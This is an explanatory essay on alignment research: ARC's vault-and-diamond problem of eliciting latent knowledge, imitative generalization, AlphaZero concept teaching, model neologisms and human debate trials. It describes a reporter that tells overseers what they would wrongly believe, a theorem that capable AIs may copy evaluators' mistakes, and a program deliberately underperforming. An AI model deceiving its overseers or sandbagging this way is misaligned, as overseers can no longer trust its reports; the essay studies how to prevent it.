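Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) presented the problem as a puzzle about a vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wrote the paper for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano had founded.

An AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and devices that can stop a robber. A network in the AI, called the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI chooses actions whose predicted video would look good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them only by the video. If a sequence of actions replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the video looks just as good as if the diamond were safe.

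The predictor must in some sense contain information about the fake, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show. ARC wanted to use this information to find out whether the diamond is still there. Engineers would add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in words. They would train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly when people aren't sure.

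Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator works out what the predictor's internal state means in human terms. For example, the predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks which of these places they fall in. The human simulator ignores almost all of the internal state and uses the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

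| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy robber takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled robber leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains only cases like the first two rows, because people can't label the third correctly. Both reporters get a perfect score on that data, so the score gives no reason to expect one over the other. If people label a case wrongly, the simulator scores higher because it makes the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues set this aside by assuming that the labels contain no errors.

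### Better labels from better-informed people

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a case where it could go wrong.

The builder might have someone operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator uses flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates the observer would get the answer wrong. But the breaker can imagine a reporter that simulates someone who checks for all one hundred. It gives the right answers in training, because human operators use only flaws that people can think of, but fails later when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

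The obvious remedy is to teach people about transistors. The builder proposes that AI assistants help people learn by reading, weighing arguments and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". People could train the assistants safely through amplification, which uses the tree of humans, or through debate. With this help, an operator could tamper with the camera in ways she would never have thought of alone, and label those cases correctly.

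Such assistants might be unsafe or dishonest for many reasons, but Christiano and colleagues assume that none of these problems arise and that the assistants do their honest best. They still find a counterexample: gradient descent may be a more efficient way to learn than science.

The predictor got its knowledge through millions of small adjustments that nobody had to understand, but the assistants have to reach the same knowledge through steps that make sense to people. There is no obvious reason why the two processes should take the same amount of work, and for some kinds of knowledge the assistants' scientific approach may take far more.

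Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shape a protein folds into. Training a model that can also explain, step by step, why a particular protein folds as it does could easily cost much more than training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. Biologists might then stop looking for explanations and just train large networks, knowing only that the networks' predictions come true.

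People could rely on such a network to predict protein shapes, as they could rely on the stock-market program's forecasts, because they can check its record. But in the vault example, the predictor's record covers only what the camera shows, and the vault's owner cares about the diamond itself.

### A budget for the tree

The amount of computation matters because ARC wanted a method that people would use. Christiano and colleagues compare any safe method with an "unaligned benchmark", the system that developers would get if they trained for performance alone. They require the safe method to perform about as well and to take only a little more computation. If it takes much more, some developers will be tempted to use the benchmark instead.

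An example with invented numbers shows how this limits the tree. Suppose the benchmark uses 100 units of computation and learns 1,000 facts about how the vault's sensors can fail, or ten facts per unit. The assistants need one unit to discover and explain each fact. If the safe method may use 10% more computation than the benchmark, the assistants get 10 units and explain 10 facts. People can then correctly label any tampering that depends on those 10. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people gets every label right, but it will miss tampering that depends on any of the other 990.

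With 1,000 units, the assistants could explain everything, but the whole system would use 1,100 units, eleven times as much as the benchmark. This counts against using the tree to oversee AI in practice, but not against the factored cognition hypothesis, which allows any number of workers.

Larger models would leave more facts unexplained. A benchmark that uses 1,000 units and learns 10,000 facts would leave 100 units for the assistants. They would still explain 1% of the facts, but the number of unexplained facts would rise from 990 to 9,900. If explaining gets harder as models grow, as Dai expected, the share of facts explained would also fall.

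Dai had raised a narrower version of this objection in 2018, when he suspected that linguistics would be harder for a model to learn than translation. The 2021 version applies to anything that training can discover. It also assumes much more in the tree's favor, namely that the workers cooperate, reason well and never mislead anyone.

It is less clear that enough resources would always solve the problem. A reader asked whether ARC knew of any solution that worked but required too many resources. Christiano replied that doing science with AI help did seem to work with enough computing power, and that this was one reason to emphasize efficiency. Without that emphasis, ARC would have needed stranger and stranger counterexamples. But he didn't know of a method certain to succeed even with exponentially more resources. Nobody knows how long people would take to discover everything that gradient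 descent can find, or whether they ever would.

### How much the argument assumes

Christiano and colleagues don't show that the failure in their counterexample will happen. In their game, one plausible failure is enough to reject a method. They say somebody might still show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but they don't see how.

They set such a strict standard because a method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace it. They also hoped that a solution for every case would be quicker to find, because they could test ideas on simple imaginary examples instead of waiting for experiments. In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that such a solution exists. But a method that fails in some imaginable case may still work on the models people actually build.

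The tree would have much less to discover if large language models think mostly in human concepts that researchers have yet to find, which Christiano and colleagues accept is possible. They don't expect an AI to understand the world through some deeper physics while people think in terms of ordinary objects. They worry more about messy computations that predict well but have no short description in any terms.

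The people in the tree also don't have to discover everything from scratch, because they can inspect the trained predictor. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the program that simulates our universe. It might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years to work out the program's rules, but with the program in front of us, we might need only a few years to see which parts of it correspond to people and objects, and the right answer might "click into place". Christiano had the same hope for bridging hypotheses in 2019, but in 2021 he and his colleagues were not satisfied with it, because they couldn't say how people would recognise the right correspondence in general.

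An overseer may not need to understand very much. In the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra considered a robber whose technology is so advanced that the AI couldn't explain it to people with the resources available. People would still understand that the diamond is gone. In the example with 1,000 facts, a reporter that can translate the diamond's location would reveal the theft whichever fact the robber had used. Explaining the other 990 facts would take too many resources to train that reporter by teaching people to label every kind of tampering, but this doesn't show that the reporter itself would need a lot of resources.

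### Making the honest reporter easier to learn

Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for ways to favor the translator even when both reporters give the same answers in training. One idea is to penalize computation, because the simulator has to infer a person's beliefs from the video, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. This helps only if the lookup takes little computation. If the predictor tracks 10¹³ variables, finding the ones that represent the diamond may take more computation than simulating a person.

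Another idea is to reward the reporter for answering early, before the predictor has finished working out the video. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond. But suppose the robber first rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond, and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the theft is not yet certain. A reporter rewarded for answering early can say "safe" at that point.

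People could also compare answers across cases. Suppose two robberies are almost identical, but the tampering is visible in only one of them. The simulator reports tampering only in that case, and somebody who sees both answers may become suspicious. A more sophisticated reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent. Christiano and colleagues thought it would probably find a way to do this with little computation in some cases, but they called this argument "very far from watertight".

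### Understanding the system instead of searching for it

In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint (2020), another alignment researcher, draws a broader conclusion from the problem of inaccessible information. Flint imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People there train a network that successfully predicts where the planets will appear in the sky. They also want it to explain why the planets move as they do. Since nobody knows the laws, they can only reward explanations that are short and sound plausible, and these may be false.

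Flint thought this was a good argument against any method that searches through many possible systems and selects one by its behavior. People design chopsticks, aeroplanes and microwaves with some understanding of why the design will work, rather than having one half of a factory turn out random shapes while the other half scores them. Flint thought AI researchers should do more of this kind of design.

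Christiano replied that in AI, search was doing much better than design. He was more hopeful about future design, because AI systems might do the designing and could then also use large amounts of computing power. He saw his job as preparing for a world where search continues to outperform design. Another commenter noted that even a system its builders fully understand will change once it learns from reading a book. This limits what design can achieve, because a system learns most of the knowledge people want to uncover only after it has been designed.

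One reader doubted Flint's assumption that the network must have learned Newton's laws. Ancient astronomers made good predictions about the sky without them. If the network has learned only a similar set of rules, it lacks the law of gravity itself, not just a way to express it, and no method of questioning it will help.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, thought that making an AI safe might always reduce its performance somewhat. In a review of Christiano's argument, she pointed out that debate rewards whatever would convince a judge and amplification rewards whatever a person would come up with, which are both only stand-ins for what people want. An AI with a simple goal of its own can use everything it knows to pursue that goal directly. She expected any method for getting at inaccessible information to either reduce performance further or create a new way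 to fail.

She herself hoped that developers would deploy safe superhuman AI some time before anybody deployed a dangerous one, and use that time to set up defenses. With that lead, the safe AI would not need to be as competitive. In the budget example, a system that costs eleven times as much might be good enough if its developers were far enough ahead.

### A theorem about feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the problem of the two reporters a precise mathematical form. It considers an AI that learns to answer questions using feedback from an evaluator, which can be a person or any other procedure that judges its answers. In one example, an AI learns to say whether code is correct. Human engineers label all the training examples correctly but would miss the subtle errors in some harder code. In training, an AI that predicts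 whether the code is correct therefore gives the same answers as one that predicts what an engineer would say.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training and the AI can learn to predict them, any sufficiently capable AI will copy the evaluator instead of being honest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the AI may still learn to copy the evaluator if the training method does not favor one AI over another that does equally well in training.

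An amplification tree is an evaluator in this sense. A larger tree makes mistakes in fewer situations, but the theorem applies as long as it would make any. The theorem shows only that training might produce a dishonest AI, not how likely this is. It doesn't cover methods that look inside the AI and favor honest computations, like those Christiano and colleagues had tried to find. It also assumes that the AI and the evaluator divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't address ontology mismatch.

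### What ARC is now betting on

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then looked for such methods. It planned to find explanations of why a network behaves as it does, and then check whether the same explanation applies to a new case. If the camera usually shows a diamond because there is one, a case where it shows one for another reason should stand out. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes finding the explanations as the main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to think it would be feasible.

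David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, gave several reasons for his scepticism in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One was that a limited budget forces ARC to choose which parts of a network's behavior to explain. He thought ARC couldn't explain anything interesting without a good way to make this choice, and that nobody knew of one. ARC has since replied that its plan has changed and no longer seems to need this.

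The new plan is to explain the network while it is still learning. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC hopes to detect each piece of structure as training adds it and use it to improve a second program that estimates how the network will behave. If this works, nobody will have to reverse-engineer the finished network, and the compute needed to explain it might grow roughly in proportion to the compute needed to train it.

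Christiano, who had left ARC, came back in 2026 as its executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he frames the efficiency argument as a bet that explaining something a network does is not much harder than finding it was. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and usually managed to explain them by hand too. Christiano hopes that gradient descent can likewise find explanations for what it has found. He thinks this is less than 50% likely, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

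The counterexample from 2021 is still unresolved, and the person who did most to develop it thinks it is probably right about the resources required. ARC also still requires its methods to be competitive, and Christiano says it is prepared to give up any that scales less well than training itself. So far its methods can't fully explain even very small networks built for simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

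These explanations would also be of little use to a tree of people. When a reader asked what ARC would learn from a chess program, Christiano said that an explanation should predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. If the program sometimes played below its ability, the estimate would fall in those games. But the explanation would not teach anyone the rules of chess or show that the program was underperforming on purpose. ARC is looking for a number that people can use to detect when something is wrong, and has largely given up on having them follow the reasoning.

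To get a useful warning, ARC still has to specify what the number should measure. Christiano would like to define the diamond as whatever normally causes the camera to show one, but admits this is far from a complete answer. A commenter objected that no explanation of a model's computation can settle whether the model did what people intended, because that also depends on the people and the situation. This objection is stronger for a question like whether an AI has manipulated someone than for the vault, where the diamond is either on the pedestal or not.

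## 2020 to 2026: turning a network's knowledge into notes or lessons people can use

If it would take people too much work to discover what training discovers, a computer could search for a version they can read. Christiano proposed this in 2020, about a month after he described the problem of inaccessible information. In his method, now known as imitative generalization, a computer looks for written notes that would help people predict a large set of data. People then use the best notes to judge new cases.

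Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explained it in 2021 using photographs of dogs. Suppose people want to label new photos by breed, but none of them knows what a husky looks like. They have a large set of labelled photos in which every husky is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photos are on grass. A network trained in the ordinary way may learn to call a dog a husky whenever the bottom half of the picture is white. This rule works on all the labelled photos but fails when a husky is on grass. A person who has never seen a husky would still prefer the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, because she knows that a dog's breed doesn't depend on where it is standing.

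### Scoring a note

Write *z* for a note, *x* for a photo and *y* for its label. The computer looks for the note with the highest value of

log Prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum runs over all the labelled photos. Prior(*z*) is how probable people consider the note before they see the data. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that somebody who accepts the note would give to the correct label.

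Suppose note A describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. People find this plausible and give it a prior of 0.6. Someone who relies on it gives each correct label a probability of 0.7. Note B describes a husky as a dog with a dark mask and often one blue eye and one brown. This sounds odd to people who have never seen one, so they give it a prior of only 0.01, but someone who relies on it gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. These are the scores, using natural logarithms:

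| Labelled photos | Score of note A | Score of note B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.51 | −4.61 |
| 16 | −6.22 | −6.29 |
| 17 | −6.57 | −6.40 |
| 100 | −36.18 | −15.14 |

Note A starts out 60 times as probable as note B. Each label multiplies the odds in favor of B by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. After 16 labels the odds have shifted by a factor of 56, and after 17 by a factor of 72, so B overtakes A at the 17th label.

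Suppose note C describes a husky as any dog on a white background. It predicts the old labels exactly as well as B does, but people give it a prior of one in a million. B remains 10,000 times as probable as C, however many old photos there are, because only people's priors separate the two notes.

This protection has limits. If someone who relied on C gave each label a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.9, C would overtake B at the 834th photo, and networks often learn from billions of examples. People's judgment can decide between notes that predict equally well, but if an absurd note predicts the old data slightly better, that advantage soon outweighs their judgment.

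### Who makes the leap to new cases

People can't judge every note the computer tries against every photo, so one network learns to predict how plausible people would find a note, and another learns to predict how they would label a photo if they accepted the note. As the search moves on to new kinds of notes, people judge some of those too, and the networks train on their judgments. After the search, people use the winning note to label a sample of the new photos, and a final network learns to label the rest in the same way.

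The final network only has to generalize from some of the new photos to others of the same kind, which networks do well. People handle the harder generalization, from snow to grass.

This ensures that the answers are good on average, but not that every answer is safe. A commenter imagined a network that learns from N human answers and then answers 10N questions. If it gives a disastrous answer about once in every 10N questions, it has a 90% chance of giving none during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that developers would need another method for failures this rare. But he thought people first had to be able to tell good answers from bad ones, and the notes were meant to make that possible.

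Another commenter asked why developers couldn't train a model to give predictions with explanations, and penalize explanations that sounded wrong. Barnes replied that nothing would make the explanation match the reasoning behind the prediction. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 similarly didn't match the method it used. In imitative generalization, people use the note to make the predictions themselves, so a note that leaves out something important gets a low score.

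A note about carrying the 1 would still get a high score, because people who follow it also get 95. The method is meant to reproduce what a network has learned about the world, and doesn't reveal how the network works. Barnes mainly wanted overseers to have the model's knowledge so that they could foresee the consequences of a plan it suggested.

### A note too long to read

A page or two of notes might be enough for the dog example. But to compete with a large network, people may need notes that contain about as much information as the network does. If that took a billion words, one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need 7.6 years to read them once. A worker with 15 minutes could read 3,750 words.

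Christiano therefore wanted to use an amplification tree or a debate to read the notes, which could then be as long as a library. Workers in the tree would look up only the parts that matter to a question. In a debate, two models would argue about what the notes imply for a particular case and quote short passages, so the judge would not have to read the rest.

Barnes thought the notes would also let the tree answer questions that would otherwise take an unreasonable amount of computation. Some facts become apparent only from a very large set of data, and workers without notes would have to go through all of it whenever a question depended on such a fact. The notes let them read what the computer has already found. This is the most direct reply to the argument that training finds things more efficiently than people do, because people no longer have to find them.

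This approach works only if searching for notes is nearly as easy as ordinary training. Since gradient descent doesn't work on sentences, Christiano suggested training a model to write notes as people would, then searching over short lists of numbers that each stand for a full set of notes. The notes might never be written out in full, because the model could produce whichever part a worker asked for.

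He later changed his mind about the notes. He told a reader that he now expected them to be about as large as the network and to resemble its structure, since they had to compete with it. He said this seemed really hard and might just restate the original problem.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Barnes imagined a blind person labelling photos using only written notes. That person would have to go through the pixels one at a time and calculate where the edges are. Giving the person a network with captions, such as "neuron 327 indicates dog ears", would be much easier. Someone who knew which parts of the network detect ears, tails and fluffy coats could label the photo, and answer other questions about it, without knowing how those parts work.

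But a caption might be wrong. If it describes a snow detector as a husky detector, people who rely on it will still label all the old photos correctly. To notice the mistake, they would have to look at how the parts connect and see that ears and tails don't affect the detector. A caption is in effect a bridging hypothesis, and people have to decide which captions to trust by judging which are plausible.

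One commenter doubted that people could do this, arguing that people are bad at judging how probable even simple claims are, which is why they need science, and that notes would contain many claims that affect each other. Barnes answered that people would only have to say whether a change made the notes more or less plausible, and that a tree could help them. She wasn't sure how serious the problem would be.

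Barnes also gave an encouraging example. Researchers at OpenAI had built a collection of pictures showing what the parts of several image networks respond to, and they learned a lot about recognising dog breeds by looking through it. But people are unusually good with images, and she thought it much less clear how to help someone follow notes about protein folding.

### Notes that leave out the diamond

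In their report on the vault, Christiano and colleagues assume all these practical problems can be solved. The computer then finds the best notes it can, using as much computation as the unaligned benchmark does. These notes might include facts about transistors that no scientist has discovered. People who had read them could recognise tampering that depends on those facts and label it correctly.

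The notes still might not help anyone find the diamond. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the notes would add to what people know about transistors without changing their ideas about diamonds and robbers. But the notes are scored on prediction, and the notes that score best may not use those ideas at all. This is an ontology mismatch, where a model's concepts don't correspond in any simple way to human ones.

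Suppose the notes consist of a thousand numbered quantities, rules for updating them, and instructions for turning them into a picture. A reader who follows the rules can predict that the camera will show a diamond at noon. But she doesn't know which numbers to look at to find out whether the diamond is really there. She is in the same position as the "human transistors" in Dai's version of the translation problem.

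The notes could also keep the word "diamond" but with a different meaning, such as whatever makes the camera show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues consider this just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. A reader would then report a convincing fake as the real diamond.

They penalize notes that people find improbable, which favors familiar concepts. But as with the husky on snow, this helps only if notes that use familiar concepts predict almost as well as the best notes that don't use them.

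A mismatch can also arise outside physics. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from strange principles about how ideas spread through a society, without considering what any individual believes or wants. It could still predict what a particular person will say, but people who learned its principles would not learn from them what that person thinks.

People could still study such notes and hope that the right correspondence would be obvious once somebody found it, as with the program that simulates our universe. Christiano and colleagues would have accepted a procedure for recognising the correspondence even if nobody had time to carry it out, as long as a team of people or an amplification tree could do so given enough time.

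They didn't even have that, so they were back at the original problem. A reporter trained to translate the notes into human concepts might instead predict what a person who had read the notes would believe. The problem of finding the right translation is called ontology identification.

An honest translator may not be simpler than a simulated person, even though it only needs to define a few concepts. If the notes describe atoms, defining a person or a diamond may take many steps. The definition gets longer the further the notes are from everyday concepts, while simulating a person gets no more complicated.

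Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing reporters, during training, that work with many different sets of notes. The penalty would fall on a simulator, which works with any notes that predict the same video. A translator might decide whether the diamond is there by checking whether the 38th and 187th quantities in the notes are equal, and with any other set of notes its answers would be gibberish. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by memorizing what the notes should look like and giving nonsense answers whenever they were different. This takes little memory if the notes are simple, as they would be if they described a great many atoms that all obey the same few laws.

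Researchers who directly study the inside of a network face the same difficulty. If "there is a diamond in the room" corresponds to one neuron, they can find that neuron and check how it relates to others. If it corresponds to a complicated combination of millions of neurons, their tools could easily produce a spurious combination that gives the answers the researchers expect. Christiano and colleagues thought ontology identification might be 50% of what remained to be solved, or only 5%.

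A commenter on *notes on learning the prior* considered two ways people might be safe if the model still knew more than the notes contained. The predictions people could make might be close enough to the model's that the difference wasn't dangerous, or the model might be restricted to acting on knowledge that people could read. The commenter thought the second option would need a solution to something like the vault problem, and the notes were supposed to provide that solution.

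### Do game-playing networks use human concepts?

Chess is a good place to look for mismatches between human concepts and a network's, because people have spent centuries naming chess concepts and some networks play far better than people do. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many close correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. This is good evidence that a network can arrive at human concepts without imitating people.

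The overlap may be smaller in a network's deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. If a concept is present in half the positions, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The deeper layers might still store these concepts in a form that the test can't detect. But someone who captioned the early layers correctly would learn less than she thought about how the network chooses a move.

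Chess is also an easy case for finding a correspondence, because the network and the player at least share a board, pieces and rules, and the position of every piece is visible.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People may be able to learn a machine's concepts even if nobody can put them into words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and people did not, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title.

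To find an idea, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it considered worse. At each point in a line, a layer of the network contains a list of numbers. Write *z*⁺ₜ for the list after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ for the list after *t* moves of a worse one. A concept is a list of weights *v* for which

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

at every step, with as few nonzero weights as possible. For example, suppose a layer has three numbers. The preferred line produces (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1), while a worse line produces (2, 3, 4) and then (3, 4, 5). The second number is higher in the preferred line both times, so weights of (0, 1, 0) satisfy the condition. Whatever the second number represents, AlphaZero's plan leads to more of it. Schut and colleagues also reversed the condition to find things that a plan avoids.

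Schut and colleagues found the concepts without having to guess in advance what they would be. To focus on what AlphaZero learned late in training, they used positions where two versions of it, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves as best. They then filtered the concepts in two ways.

First, a concept had to be teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. Schut and colleagues trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. Second, a concept had to be new to people. The researchers checked whether they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in games between grandmasters. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every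 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best continuations. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
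|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Every player improved, and the overall share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. On average, they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but it must be at least 0.3, given the results for the individual concepts. Even with the larger error, the improvement is probably not due to chance.

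It is less clear what the players learned. They may have noticed that the answers tended to be surprising and started looking for unusual moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely for players who look for such moves all the time. No grandmaster studied random positions for comparison. The study did make that comparison for the artificial student, which improved much more after training on a concept's own positions than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

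In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn near the king, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and gain a long-term advantage. Without the pawn's advance, White would have been losing after the sacrifice. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and two of four after studying it.

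Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting weaknesses to reach strategic goals, often by improving the position of one's pieces, which would fit a lot of good chess. They admit it isn't clear what the examples have in common or what makes them a single concept for AlphaZero. So the grandmaster apparently learned something that the player, the researchers and the network were all unable to state. If so, the lesson passed the network's intuition to a person without explaining it.

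This supports one part of imitative generalization. The final set of puzzles measured how well people who had studied a lesson could predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions, much as a note is scored. Schut and colleagues also used an artificial student in place of people when they chose the lessons. But the lessons contained only example positions with good continuations, without written rules, and the grandmasters learned from them as chess players usually do.

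The study gives little support to the idea that a tree of small questions could do the same. The players didn't split anything into subquestions, and they needed decades of experience and a lot of time for each puzzle. Schut and colleagues chose champions because they suspected only people at the limits of human knowledge could learn these concepts. A worker in a tree could give the next worker the example positions, but not what she had learned from them, so each worker would have to study them herself. A tree could use grandmasters who had already taken the lessons, but then the learning would have happened outside the tree.

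### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught concepts without describing them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for such concepts. A word lets people refer to a concept before they understand it, combine the word with others and gradually learn what it means.

They also think new words would prevent a common mistake. In 2017, researchers found a neuron that tracked quite well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". This name makes it easy for people to assume that the neuron represents what they mean by sentiment. An unfamiliar name would remind them that it probably differs in ways they haven't discovered.

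Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe anything without new words, by combining enough existing ones, but they compare this to having to describe a house every time one wants to mention it. Short names would be useful in a tree, where workers can read and write very little. A new word would work much like one of Ought's pointers, except that it may have no text for a worker to open.

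Hewitt and colleagues create a new word by adding it to a language model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent it. In one experiment, Google's Gemma model answered each of many requests several times and rated its own answers. The researchers then trained a new word to stand for the difference between the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. When asked for an answer that was extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for one that was extremely "not good".

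People can learn something from such a word by using it. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", Gemma refused to give one, and it often gave refusals its lowest ratings. People can learn from this that refusing affects the ratings, but they learn it by looking at the answers, which they could have done without a new word.

### Asking the model what a word means

It would be quicker if the model could define the word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues found that it sometimes can. They trained new words for a small version of Gemma using only examples of the answers each word should produce. They then asked the model, which had never seen the words defined, what they meant.

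This is related to a broader finding that a model trained only on examples of a behavior can sometimes describe it. Hewitt and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues (2025) on this ability. For instance, a model trained to give positive answers might become more likely to say that its answers tend to be positive. If this were reliable, people could learn how training had changed a model by asking it, even if they couldn't tell from the data.

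A model can also make up such descriptions, so Hewitt and colleagues tested its descriptions of seven simple properties, including length, flattery and deliberate mistakes. They replaced the new word in a request with the model's description of it and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. On average, the new words produced 92% of the difference between the model's normal answers and the training examples. The model's longer descriptions produced 83%, and the first synonym it suggested produced 25%.

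Some results differed greatly from the average. One word made the model use "like" far more often than usual, but the model's description of that word had only 32% of the effect. The model had learned a simple habit that it could not describe well. People also already had names for all seven properties, so the results give little evidence about whether a model could describe a concept that is new to people.

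One result suggests that a description may work on a model without meaning anything to people. Hewitt and colleagues had trained a word to make Gemma answer in a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" to various questions cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini, a larger Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

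Imitative generalization could have the same problem, because it also uses a network to predict what people would do with a note. A search through enough notes might find one that affects the network the way "lack" affects Gemma, even though it would make no sense to people. To guard against this, Barnes's version has people keep judging new notes during the search, and the network keeps learning from their judgments. That works for notes a person can read, but if the notes are as long as a library, people have to rely on a tree or a debate to find the passage that makes no sense.

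## 2020 to 2026: debate when nobody can point to the flaw in an argument

If notes are as long as a library, people need help finding the passage that matters. Debate looked like a good way to provide it, because it can draw on intuitions that an amplification tree has to leave out, since each worker in the tree can use only what fits into a short question. A debater can use everything it has learned, including hunches it can't explain, to decide which part of the opponent's argument to attack, and the judge has to understand only the last small step.

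In an encouraging early test, Irving and colleagues had a simple program judge which digit a handwritten image showed, using only six of its pixels. The program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two other programs, arguing for different digits, chose the pixels.

Debate theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the false step. In the prime-counting example, Bob can expose Alice's false total only because he knows the correct count for each half of the range. A debater who senses that the total is wrong, but can't tell which half is wrong, would find it much harder to expose the error.

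### Physics questions for people who don't know physics

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the tests in *Writeup*. Two people who understood a physics problem debated it in front of a judge who did not. One debater was honest and the other defended a wrong answer. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts.

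The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes of reading. The early debates fell well short, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided awkward questions and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their arguments.

The team responded by having debaters state short claims and then argue about one disputed claim at a time. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water, but the ice and its air together do not. The debater could switch between these two meanings of "the iceberg" depending on which part of the argument was being challenged.

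The remedy was cross-examination, which let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before it was clear which claim would be attacked. People can't be copied, so the team approximated this with teammates or by replaying part of the debate.

One problem remained, which came up when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. When she argued the honest side, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake.

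### A hundred steps and one fault

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a general problem in *Debate update*, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into many plausible steps, where nobody can find the faulty step.

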